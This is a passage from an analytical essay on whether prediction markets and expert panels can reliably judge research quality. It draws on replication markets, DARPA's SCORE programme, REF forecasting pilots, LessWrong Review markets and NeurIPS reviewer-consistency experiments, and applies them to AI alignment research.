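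But the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate from only 32 people. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) describes a similar problem in a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. The survey team had 371 samples known to contain no antibodies, of which three tested positive. Those 371 samples were too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, so the team could not reliably tell true positives from false ones. It later collected results from 2,953 more samples.

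A young field has far fewer than 3,000 false claims that its experts have already judged. Suppose the field had accepted seven of ten claims that turned out true and three of ten that turned out false. The estimates would be 0.7 for *s* and 0.3 for *f*, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.35 to 0.93 for *s* and from about 0.07 to 0.65 for *f*. Twenty settled claims are therefore too few to rule out that the field accepts true and false claims equally often. If it does, *s* − *f* is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the price contains no information about the truth.

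Even a longer record would probably make experts look more accurate than they are. The estimate of *f* leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, and the claims a field has settled are also likely to be the easier ones. Edwards and colleagues warn that error rates measured in one group are useful only if they carry over to the group being studied. In AI alignment, experts' record on claims that a benchmark later tested might be a poor guide to how well they judge arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

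A small gap between *s* and *f* also magnifies ordinary pricing errors. If the price is off by 2 cents, the estimate of the traders' belief is off by 20 percentage points in the near-random field, but by only 2.5 points in the reliable field. Page and Clemen found that the 20-cent contracts they checked on Intrade were about 5 cents too expensive, and an error of that size would make the correction useless in the near-random field.

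Under the model's assumptions, the price must lie between *f* and *s*, as long as *s* is larger. A contract at $0.05 therefore implies that traders expect the field to accept false claims of that kind at most 5 per cent of the time. This is only the traders' opinion of the judges, which may be too generous.

Someone who knew both rates could also build the correction into the contract. It would pay (1 − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) if the field accepted the claim, and its holder would owe *f* / (*s* − *f*) if the field rejected it. On average the contract would be worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so its price would equal *p*. In the reliable field, the holder would receive $1.125 or owe 12.5 cents. In the near-random field, the holder would receive $5.50 or owe $4.50, a large gamble for a contract worth at most a dollar on average.

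*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) applies the same idea to forecasters' scores. On average, a forecaster scored against an unreliable verdict gets the score she would have got against the truth, if the scorer knows the verdict's two error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes the remaining challenge in scoring scientific claims this way as finding a stand-in for the truth with known error rates. The paper's method estimates these rates from all participants' predictions on many questions. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), such estimates approach the true rates under certain assumptions as the numbers of forecasters and events grow, but a young field has few forecasters and few events.

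### Theranos

The statistician Roger Peng doubted that traders can tell us much about truth. In November 2015 he published a blog post, also called *Prediction Markets for Science*, about an experiment in which psychologists bet on replications. He argued that the stock market is a good way to find out what people will pay for a share of Apple, but may be a poor guide to what the company is worth. Somebody has to run an experiment to find out whether a hypothesis is true, and few traders will have done so, since the market is meant to save the cost of experiments. Traders contribute opinions, and Peng was not sure how valuable those are early in an investigation.

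Peng's example was Theranos, a private company that claimed to run accurate blood tests on a tiny sample. Investors valued it at $9 billion. He pointed out that outsiders still had no data on whether the tests were accurate, although anyone judging by the financial markets alone would have had to conclude from the size of the investment that they were.

Theranos's blood tests were not accurate. In *USA v. Holmes*, Judge Nguyen (2025) recounts the evidence from the trials of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani. Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but only ever ran twelve on the Edison, its own device for testing patients' blood. Employees testified that the Edison consistently failed quality checks. During demonstrations, staff let investors believe that a Theranos machine was testing their blood, while secretly running some samples on other companies'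 equipment. Theranos's own laboratory later concluded that every test result from the Edison could have affected a patient.

In September 2018, Theranos told its stockholders that it intended to dissolve and that they would receive nothing because it could not pay its creditors in full (Theranos, 2018). Juries convicted both executives of fraud in 2022. *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025, along with an order to pay victims $452 million.

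Theranos shows that a high price can rest on a false belief, but it differs from a research-quality market in two ways. Its shares were not publicly traded, so sceptics had no easy way to bet against it, whereas anyone who doubts a paper can buy the "unsound" contract. A prediction market could also have been settled by comparing the Edison with a conventional laboratory. Sceptics would have profited from that contract, including any employee who had seen the quality checks fail and was willing to trade. Such an employee's opinion would have reflected data that outsiders lacked, so Peng's contrast between opinion and data is too sharp.

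His objection is much stronger against a market settled by people's judgment. A contract that paid if investors still admired Theranos at the end of 2014 would have rewarded people who believed in the company. A contract on continental drift settled by geologists' opinion in 1930 would likewise have rewarded Wegener's opponents.

### When traders fail to combine what they know

The usual answer to Peng is that a price can combine evidence scattered among many people. So far the model has taken *p* as given, but traders may settle on a probability that doesn't reflect everything they collectively know. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) shows how this can happen even when every expert is honest and reasons perfectly.

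In their example, three possibilities, H, A and B, are equally likely, and H is true. One expert has evidence that rules out A, another has evidence that rules out B, and the rest know only what is public. If the two informed experts shared their evidence, everyone would be certain of H. Instead, an organiser asks only for probabilities. Each informed expert replies that H has a probability of 1/2, and the others reply 1/3. The organiser publishes these answers and asks again.

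Everyone can now see that two experts have each ruled out something with a prior probability of 1/3. What they should conclude depends on whether they think both experts ruled out the same thing. If they believe the experts ruled out different possibilities, only H remains, and they agree on a probability of 1. If they wrongly believe both experts rely on the same source, they count only one possibility as ruled out and agree on 1/2. If they are unsure and consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle on about 0.69. The evidence is the same in all three cases, but only the first probability reflects it. In the reliable field, where full sharing would give a price of $0.90, the mistaken belief would give $0.50 and the uncertainty $0.65.

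Osipov and Osipov argue that a conventional market has the same problem, since a price cannot contain more information than the beliefs behind it. They cite an experiment in which participants tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. The final price matched the evidence every time when all the information was public, but the market failed to combine the information in half the cases when each participant's information was private and they could learn from each other only through prices.

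The example depends on experts not knowing what kind of evidence the others have, and the paper describes both of its extremes as unrealistic. The problem should be smaller in a field whose members publish their evidence and argue about it openly, but a market in such a field also has less private information to collect.

### When an imperfect price is good enough

A defender of these markets can reply that *s* is usually larger than *f*. Experts don't have to be very good to accept true claims more often than false ones, and as long as they do, the price rises with the traders' confidence that a claim is true and contains some information about the truth. In their 1978 paper on the estimator, Rogan and Gladen made *s* > *f* the minimum requirement for calling something a test.

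How informative the verdict is depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*. If a claim has an even chance of being true, acceptance raises that chance to 90 per cent in the reliable field, but only to about 55 per cent in the near-random and lenient fields. In the lenient field, rejection is more informative than acceptance, lowering the chance to 33 per cent, because a field that accepts most things seldom rejects a true claim. A very low price in that field would therefore be worth taking seriously, although a high price is weak evidence that the claim is true.

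A weak signal can be enough for someone who makes many small choices. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a field accepts 70 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones. If a funder follows up only the accepted claims, about 54 per cent of them will be true, compared with 50 per cent if the funder chose at random. Roughly four more true claims in every hundred may well justify the cost of a cheap market.

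This works only if *s* and *f* are about the same for all the claims the funder compares. Suppose the field accepts 95 per cent of true fashionable claims and 60 per cent of false ones, but only 50 per cent of true unfashionable claims and 10 per cent of false ones. A fashionable claim that traders consider 20 per cent likely to be true will trade at $0.67, and an unfashionable claim that they consider 90 per cent likely to be true will trade at $0.46. A funder who ranks claims by price will therefore favour the one that traders think is probably false, even though *s* is much larger than *f* in both groups.

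A weak signal is also not enough when a single mistake would do great harm. In the field that accepts 60 per cent of false claims, 30 of the 65 accepted claims are false. If a developer deployed a powerful AI system because such a field had accepted the claim that it was safe, there would be a nearly even chance that the claim was false, and a perfect forecast of the field's verdict would not reduce that risk.

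## How well do forecasters do when an experiment settles the bet?

When a replication settles a bet, anyone can compare the price with a measured result. Replication markets are therefore the best evidence on whether traders can recognise sound research. Traders have beaten chance by a moderate margin on published findings in psychology and economics. In newer areas they have mostly done worse, although the samples are too small to show why.

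### The early replication markets

The experiment Roger Peng wrote about in 2015 was the first of four similar projects. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues gave each trader $100 to bet on 44 studies from leading psychology journals. A contract paid $1 if a replication found an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. Traders could read about the original study and the planned replication. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 71 per cent of the 41 completed replications, compared with 58 per cent for a survey taken beforehand.

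*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes...* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021) describes three more projects with much the same design. They covered experiments in economics, social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and a mixture of new and classic effects in psychology. The correlation between price and outcome, which would be 0 for useless prices and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.30 in economics but 0.84 for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments.

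Across 103 findings from the four projects, the markets were right 73 per cent of the time and the surveys 66 per cent, and the correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.58. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prices overestimated the chance of replication by 14 percentage points on average.

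Traders could have achieved much of this accuracy using only the original paper's p-value. In the pooled data, 74 per cent of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those with a higher one. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, as often as the markets were. The prices still contained more information than this rule, whose correlation with the outcomes was 0.46, because a price can also reflect how likely a finding is to replicate.

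Chandrashekar and colleagues ran markets in 2019 and 2020 on 28 classic findings about social behaviour and decision making, which students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating. Prices implied that 70 per cent would replicate, and 57 per cent did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Market prices correctly predicted 18 of the 28 results, as did the survey, while predicting success every time would have been right for 16. The markets' Brier score was 0.22, compared with about 0.24 for a forecaster who knew only the overall replication rate. The researchers concluded that markets can complement replications but are a poor substitute for them.

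### The SCORE programme

The largest test so far comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 replicated. The median effect on a correlation scale was 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the replications.

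Two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, collected human forecasts of whether about 3,000 papers would replicate. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. repliCATS had people in small groups give private estimates, discuss them and revise them, then pooled the results with a formula. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) could check these forecasts against only 37 replications. Both teams had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen paper that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen paper that did not about three times in four.

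The best version of Replication Markets classified 76 per cent of papers correctly, and the best version of repliCATS classified 78 per cent. (A press release, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reverses the two figures.) The difference amounts to one of the 37 papers. Using the best version also flatters the results, because *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of that team's data, lists 38 ways of pooling the judgments, and one of them was bound to do well. The median version scored 73 per cent for Replication Markets and 68 per cent for repliCATS. The confidence interval for the 73 per cent runs from roughly 57 to 85 per cent.

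Three other teams built automated forecasting systems, and none was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams designed these systems to predict the human experts' assessments. The systems matched the spread of human judgments modestly well, but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A forecaster can evidently learn something about expert opinion without learning which claims are sound. The programme began in 2019, so this result is weak evidence of what current AI models could do.

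### A belief the crowd shared

Before the SCORE forecasters looked at individual papers, they predicted replication rates for whole disciplines. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, surveyed 226 people in August 2019 and then opened a market on the same questions. The replication results came out more than six years later.

| Discipline | Average survey forecast | Replicated in SCORE | Papers tested |
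|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 43% | 24 |
| Political science | 49% | 52% | 15 |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 51% | 18 |
| Business | 43% | 47% | 36 |
| Psychology | 42% | 49% | 58 |
| Education | 42% | 63% | 13 |
| All papers | 49% | 49% | 164 |

The crowd's overall forecast was almost exactly right, but its ranking of the disciplines was wrong. It ranked economics first and education joint last, whereas in the replications economics came last and education first. The crowd also expected the replication rate to rise from 43 per cent for papers published in 2009 and 2010 to 55 per cent for those from 2017 and 2018, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year.

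The market put economics at 57 per cent and education at 39 per cent, close to the survey's figures, so betting did not correct the ranking. Many of the same people took part in both, and 44 per cent of those surveyed said they were interested in economics. These respondents were more optimistic about economics than everyone else, and Gordon and colleagues found no such effect in any other discipline.

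SCORE's figures do not prove the crowd wrong, however, because the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives confidence intervals of 28 to 64 per cent for economics and 32 to 86 per cent for education, and both include the crowd's forecast. SCORE tested a confident, widely shared belief and found no visible support for it. A panel drawn from the same community would probably have agreed with the traders.

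### Forecasts closer to a young field

Most of these forecasts concerned peer-reviewed findings in established disciplines. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) instead used research posted online in the first months of the pandemic, before peer review. Participants judged 100 claims, 29 of which were later tested in replications large enough to be informative, and 19 of those replications succeeded.

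The study compared experienced participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, with undergraduates. After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61 per cent of the claims correctly on average, and the undergraduates 69 per cent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 66 per cent. There was no sign that experience helped, but the undergraduates' lead probably means little, because it shrank to 66 per cent against 64 when the researchers pooled the estimates within each discussion group.

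A separate team ran a prediction market on the same claims, starting each contract at a price calculated from the original p-value. The starting prices classified 76 per cent of the claims correctly and the final prices 69 per cent. The difference is only two claims and could be luck, but trading did not improve the forecasts here. Over all 100 claims, the experienced participants' forecasts agreed much more closely with the market than the beginners' did (a correlation of 0.68 against 0.35), but they were no more accurate than the beginners' on the claims that replication teams tested.

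Viganola and colleagues ran markets on experiments that went beyond ordinary replication by testing established theories in new settings. The experiments were part of DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme, which was a response to a literature whose theories look plausible alone but contradict one another, like Kuhn's competing schools. The experiments used an online game to study what motivates groups to innovate. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under a stated alternative.

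Thirty-nine people traded on 22 hypotheses. Prices favoured 15 of them, but the experiments supported only five of those and one of the other seven. The market was right about 11 of the 22, or 50 per cent, while answering "no" every time would have been right about 16. Much of the error came from optimism, since the average price was 58 cents and only 27 per cent of the hypotheses were supported. The prices may still have ranked the hypotheses slightly better than chance. The rank correlation between final prices and outcomes was 0.31, too weak to rule out luck, and it rose to 0.48 when the researchers averaged prices over the second half of the trading period.

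Experts did worse still on five mouse experiments in cancer biology, which the COVID-19 paper describes. These experts had published about 90 papers each, on average, on similar topics. In a survey rather than a market, they correctly predicted whether a replication would find a significant effect in the original direction only 30 per cent of the time. None of the five experiments replicated, so roughly 70 per cent of the forecasts must have predicted success.

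### Why the newer areas might be harder

These studies are small enough that luck could explain much of their results. A market that gets 11 of 22 hypotheses right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent, and one that gets 20 of 29 preprint claims right, from about 49 to 85 per cent. The pooled replication markets' 73 per cent accuracy is well within the second range. Five mouse experiments, all with the same outcome, are too few to establish much about forecasting in cancer biology generally.

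Missing information is another possible explanation. Viganola and colleagues point out that traders in a replication market can look up the original p-value, but a theory's first test in a new setting has no original result. The other evidence fits this fairly well, since a crude rule using p-values did about as well as the pooled markets, and in the preprint study the p-values alone did slightly better than the traders. If traders' skill is largely reading the original statistics, it will be of little use for a claim that nobody has tested.

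An earlier project that Viganola and colleagues cite also counts against this explanation. Survey predictions of effect sizes in new studies, which weren't replications, correlated with the results at 0.71, so researchers can sometimes predict new results well. The innovation experiments may have been unusually hard to predict, or 39 traders may have been too few. The traders also had to predict the outcome of a Bayesian test, which traders in most earlier markets did not have to do.

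The experienced participants in the preprint study knew research methods but not the subjects, which ranged from humour in Italy during lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexican adults. Some replications used existing data instead of repeating the original procedure, and the experienced groups classified only 54 per cent of these correctly after discussion, compared with 72 per cent of those with newly collected data. The pandemic also changed people's behaviour quickly. A claim about social distancing could be true in April 2020 and false when someone tested it again, so a forecaster had to predict how far the finding would generalise as well as whether it was sound.

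### What a replication shows about a theory

For a narrow claim, a good replication is much more accurate than any panel in the earlier examples. If an effect was as large as the original study reported, the typical SCORE replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting it. If there is no effect, a standard test will find a significant result in the reported direction only about 2.5 per cent of the time. In the previous section's model, this makes *s* almost 1 and *f* about 0.025, so the price would be very close to the traders' belief. In practice *s* is lower, because many real effects are smaller than the original study reported and so easier to miss.

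The verdict also depends on how the contract defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their replications, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent depending on the criterion. Deciding what counts as the same experiment takes judgment too. Their example is a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

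Even a clearly successful replication doesn't settle whether the theory is right. Tyner and colleagues warn that the original study and the replication may share a confounding factor or a faulty measure. If a questionnaire meant to measure honesty actually measures politeness, both studies will produce the same misleading result. Traders who foresee this will correctly bet on a successful replication, but the high price won't be evidence that the theory of honesty is right.

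SCORE also checked papers for reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the original data with the original analysis, and robustness, which means getting a similar result from the original data with other reasonable analyses. Abatayo and colleagues found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 among replication, reproducibility and robustness, though sound research might be expected to do well on all three. They caution that one of these correlations is probably misleading, because whether a claim reproduced partly determined whether anyone tested its robustness.

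Economics had the lowest replication rate of the six disciplines, but about 70 per cent of its papers reproduced, compared with 25 per cent in education. The crowd that ranked economics above education would have been right if the contracts had paid on reproducibility. A market on any one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of how a paper would do on the others. Even if a result passes them all, someone still has to judge whether the theory is the best explanation of it.

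## How well do markets predict experts' ratings, and what are those ratings worth?

Few markets have paid out on experts' ratings of research, and the best documented ones concern British universities. Prices in those markets predicted the ratings moderately well, but simpler forecasts did about as well. A bigger problem is that two panels of experts often disagree when they rate the same paper.

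### Chemistry departments

Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades university departments' research and helps decide how much funding they get. Panels of academics award one to four stars, with four meaning "world-leading". In November 2014, before that year's results came out, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran a market on how 33 chemistry departments would do (*Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, 2015).

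Sixteen researchers and PhD students from chemistry departments each received points worth £30 and had two weeks to trade. The organisers turned each department's grades into a single score out of 4 and divided the possible scores into eight bands. A contract on a band paid out if the department's score fell within it, so the eight prices together implied a predicted score. The participants also estimated every department's score in a survey before trading began.

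| Forecast | Correlation with the 2014 score | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Survey average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by how well people knew each department | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The department's score in the 2008 exercise | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With only 33 departments, chance could explain these differences. Ranking the departments by their 2008 results would have cost nothing and been almost as accurate as the market's ranking. Citation counts seem to be a worse predictor. Munafo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a department's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers it has produced, only weakly predicted the 2014 results in chemistry.

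The market's predicted scores were closer to the actual scores than the survey's were, but much of this advantage came from the starting prices. All eight bands started at the same price, which implies a score of 2.75, and the weaker departments happened to score close to that. More than half the departments attracted four traders or fewer, and two attracted none, so many predictions barely moved. Cardiff's predicted score ended where it started, at 2.75, but its actual score was 3.29. The market predicted 2.85 for both Birmingham, which scored 3.01, and Liverpool, which came second in the whole exercise with 3.50.

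Some of the variation in scores probably had little to do with research quality. Departments could choose which staff to submit, and those that submitted a smaller share tended to score higher than the survey had predicted (correlation −0.68). A trader who knew which departments were selective could have profited from this without knowing any chemistry.

Munafo and colleagues wanted to include philosophy but could not recruit any traders for it. They suggest assessing a random subset of departments in full and using forecasts for the rest, which resembles Hanson's plan for historians to examine a few randomly chosen papers. They do not recommend replacing the REF with a market, because a market needs a real assessment to settle it. Estimates of the cost of the 2014 REF range from almost £60 million to about £250 million, so even a partial saving could be large.

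### Papers rated by the traders' own colleagues

A later pilot asked traders to predict the REF ratings of individual papers. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) explains that the REF publishes results only in aggregate, by institution and subject. The pilot team therefore compared its prices with the scores of mock panels, which departments set up to help them choose what to submit.

Thomson's *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* describes six markets at three universities, covering 170 research outputs in psychology, biology, chemistry, and life and environmental sciences. Each market had 4 to 31 traders. The correlation between the markets' ratings and the mock panels' scores was 0.48, so the ratings accounted for about 23% of the variation in the scores.

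Thompson, Dreber and colleagues (2022) also reported, in *Using prediction markets to estimate ratings of academic research quality*, that traders were more than 70 per cent accurate in predicting which papers would score above a certain threshold. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers passed that threshold.

The traders worked in the same departments that convened the panels, so they were predicting how their colleagues would rate other colleagues' work, and many probably knew who was on the panel. The prices may have matched the scores because both groups recognised good papers, or because both had absorbed the department's view of who does good work. *Prediction markets FAQs* (2020), published by Jisc, the education technology body that helped run the pilot, acknowledged that traders might use criteria very similar to an internal panel's. Thomson found that markets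 with more traders and more trades came closer to the panels' scores, but either explanation would produce that pattern.

For one market, the team trained statistical models to predict ratings from publication metrics such as citations. The models were about as accurate as the market, and their predictions correlated highly with its final prices. Thompson and colleagues infer that traders relied partly on the same metrics. Panels may also rely on them. *Judging a book by its cover* mentions long-standing rumours that REF panels consult lists of "four-star" journals. If they do, a trader can predict many ratings from the journal's name, and a reader who knows the journal learns little more from the price.

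The average participant spent nearly two hours on a market, which works out to about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. Some university representatives thought a small panel would be more efficient. Thomson suggests using a model to sort the clearly strong and weak papers, running a market on those in the middle, and asking a panel to read any on which the model and market disagree.

### The LessWrong Annual Review

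AI alignment also has markets that are settled by people's judgments. LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post, holds an Annual Review of posts at least a year old, which it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Users nominate posts, review them and vote. The site displays the fifty or so winners in six collections, with one on technical AI safety, one on AI strategy, and the rest on subjects such as rationality and practical advice.

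When a post reaches 100 karma (points from readers' votes), a bot opens a market on whether it will make the top fifty. The markets are on Manifold, a play-money exchange. The "2025 Top Fifty: 9%" above Sharkey's essay on interpretability is the price in one of these markets. *Announcing the LeastWrong and review winner post pages*, which introduced the markets in February 2024, expressed the hope that the Review judges enduring value better than karma does and that accurate forecasts of its results would improve writers' incentives.

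Every market starts at 14 per cent. One trader checked this figure and found that 364 of the 4,244 posts he counted for 2024 had at least 100 karma. If all fifty winners came from those 364 posts, the right starting price would be 13.7 per cent. But users can nominate any post, and if ten winners had less than 100 karma, the right price would be 11 per cent.

The same trader explained on LessWrong how he made play money from these markets. He looked for markets nobody had touched and bet against posts that readers had upvoted for reasons unlikely to matter in the Review, such as an announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death and an April Fools' joke. He also thought it obvious that a list of 45 project ideas in mechanistic interpretability would miss the top fifty, although he considered it a good post for the right reader. He was testing a theory about the site's readership,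 and wrote that "Being in tune with the vibe of LessWrong" was a useful skill for him. His bets are therefore very weak evidence about whether those 45 projects were worth doing.

Many of the markets have hardly any traders. By April 2025, only one person had traded in Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, which concerned a survey of research in the field. That person had staked 10 units of play money, and the price stood at 24 per cent. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists 40 of LessWrong's markets, apparently the busiest, and shows a median of only eight traders in June 2026. In a market with no traders, the price stays at 14 per cent and reflects nobody's opinion of the post.

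No published study appears to have compared these prices with the Review's results. Accrue lists final prices for 22 settled markets but does not give the outcomes. Even with the outcomes, final prices would overstate how well traders predict the results, because LessWrong publishes preliminary votes before the final round. Studies of Manifold as a whole don't help much. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, for example, excluded markets with fewer than three traders. Any future study would also have to account for how rarely posts win, because if 14 per cent of them do, predicting "no" every time is right 86 per cent of the time.

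The vote is a rough measure. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* reports that 196 posts had received a review and a positive total, but only 135 of the 363 voters cast six or more votes. The site also weighted votes by each user's existing voting power. Carlsmith, who drew the distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research, took first place and wrote six of the fifty winners. Those six may well be among the best posts, but a trader could have bet on them just by knowing how much LessWrong users like his work.

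Voters are supposed to judge how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, which is a different question from whether its claims are true. One reader of the February 2024 announcement thought the process gives considerable weight to originality and depth, and often favours posts that would matter a great deal if true. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched the Review of 2024's posts, acknowledges that most inquiry on LessWrong does not allow decisive experiments, and that even when people can run replicable experiments in machine learning, it is unclear how much the results reveal about the risks that motivate the work.

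In the comments, one user objected that the Review is not an attempt to falsify anything. Another pointed out that a critical review can help a post, because a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. The site displays well-supported criticism alongside the winning posts, but the market still pays out in full if a post wins.

### A market on one person's opinion

Traders in another Manifold market, *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was most significant?*, had to predict the opinion of a single judge, the market's creator. The creator defined the most significant work as the one that contributed most to progress in AI alignment and safety, and admitted that this was "obviously very subjective".

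In December 2024 the market had eleven traders. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, stood at 15 per cent. *Constitutional AI*, which describes how Anthropic trained a model using AI feedback based on written principles, stood at 6 per cent, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a highly theoretical work, stood at 5 per cent. The last two prices imply only that traders thought the creator was about equally likely to choose either work. Traders may still have considered one much more significant than the other.

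The creator had also named two works that would have been candidates for 2016 to 2019, *AI safety via debate* and *The off switch game*. For anyone trying to win the bet, this clue to the creator's taste was probably more useful than another careful reading of the papers.

### Would another panel agree?

A larger panel's ratings should depend less on one person's taste, but two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found that decisions still depend heavily on who the reviewers are. In 2014 the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

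*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers from 2021. The committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23 per cent, compared with the 35 per cent expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Counting near misses as agreement reduces the figure to 16 per cent. But each committee again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

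Suppose a market had paid $1 if the second committee accepted a paper, and a trader already knew the first committee's decision. She should have valued the contract at about 49 cents if the first committee had accepted the paper and 15 cents if it had rejected it. Even knowing that a full expert committee had accepted a paper, she could have predicted the second committee's decision only about half the time.

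The committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for special conference presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a concern for contracts like LessWrong's, which pay only if a post is among a select few. Agreement was also poor when reviewers were unsure what standard to apply. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, again with only three in common. Reviewers in a pre-paradigmatic field would presumably have that uncertainty more often.

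Researchers did not predict the verdicts on their own submissions well either. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, the median author gave a paper about a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but only about 26 per cent were accepted. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better. Forecasters were better at predicting how often the committees would disagree. Before the 2014 results came out, users of SciCast, a science-forecasting site, gave a median estimate of around 30 per cent, and the committees disagreed 26 per cent of the time. Markets could therefore help estimate how reliable a panel will be, even if they cannot predict its individual decisions.

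There is a limit to how well anyone can predict a panel's scores from the paper alone. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Suppose that each committee's score is the sum of a part common to both committees and an independent part that reflects its own members' opinions. The correlation between the committees, ρ, is then the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from the common part. A forecaster who knew only the common part would have a correlation of √ρ with a committee's scores, or about 0.74 for 2014, and would have to study the reviewers to do better.

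The REF pilot's correlation of 0.48 seems stronger given this limit. If the mock panels were as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, and the traders knew nothing about the panelists, a correlation of 0.48 would imply one of about 0.65 with the part of the score that other panels would share. But the traders worked alongside the panelists, so some of the 0.48 may have come from knowing their opinions.

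Agreement within one panel is a poor guide to whether a different panel would reach the same decision. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a combination of the paper's quality (the part on which reviewers agree), the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Once they removed harshness, the other two contributed about equally. A simulation based on these figures, with three reviewers per paper, implied that a second committee would accept about 63 per cent of the papers the first accepted, compared with about 50 per cent in the experiment. The difference could be due to chance, but the simulation also left out discussion, in which committee members can talk each other into the same view. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

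### Do reviewers recognise good work?

Even if the committees had always agreed, they could still have been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. Their decisions would match perfectly, and traders who discovered the rule could predict every decision. Cortes and Lawrence also see some benefit in inconsistency, because all committees make mistakes and it may be better if they make different ones, so that no single kind of paper is wrongly rejected every time.

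Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later to check whether the 2014 reviewers had recognised good papers. Among the 414 accepted papers in their sample, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They also traced 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, and among these, papers with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

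The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the accepted papers must have scored fairly well, and a correlation usually shrinks when the scores cover only a narrow range. Reviewers may also value things that citations don't measure, such as rigour. A paper can be cited because it is useful or fashionable, or because other researchers want to refute it. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a flawed measure, but use them because they have no independent record of which papers were right. A market that paid out on citation counts could be settled precisely and publicly, but traders would still be betting on what researchers later chose to discuss.

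For some purposes, a forecast of the rating is enough. A university choosing papers for the REF needs to predict the panel's grades because its funding depends on them. But someone deciding which alignment research to build on needs to know whether its claims are true, and peer review doesn't guarantee that even where experiments are possible, as SCORE's replications showed.

If reviewers are generally better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work, a low price would be more informative than a high one, as in the lenient field of the earlier model. But a low price on LessWrong may just mean that nobody has traded.

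## When is expert agreement evidence of truth, and does AI alignment meet the conditions?

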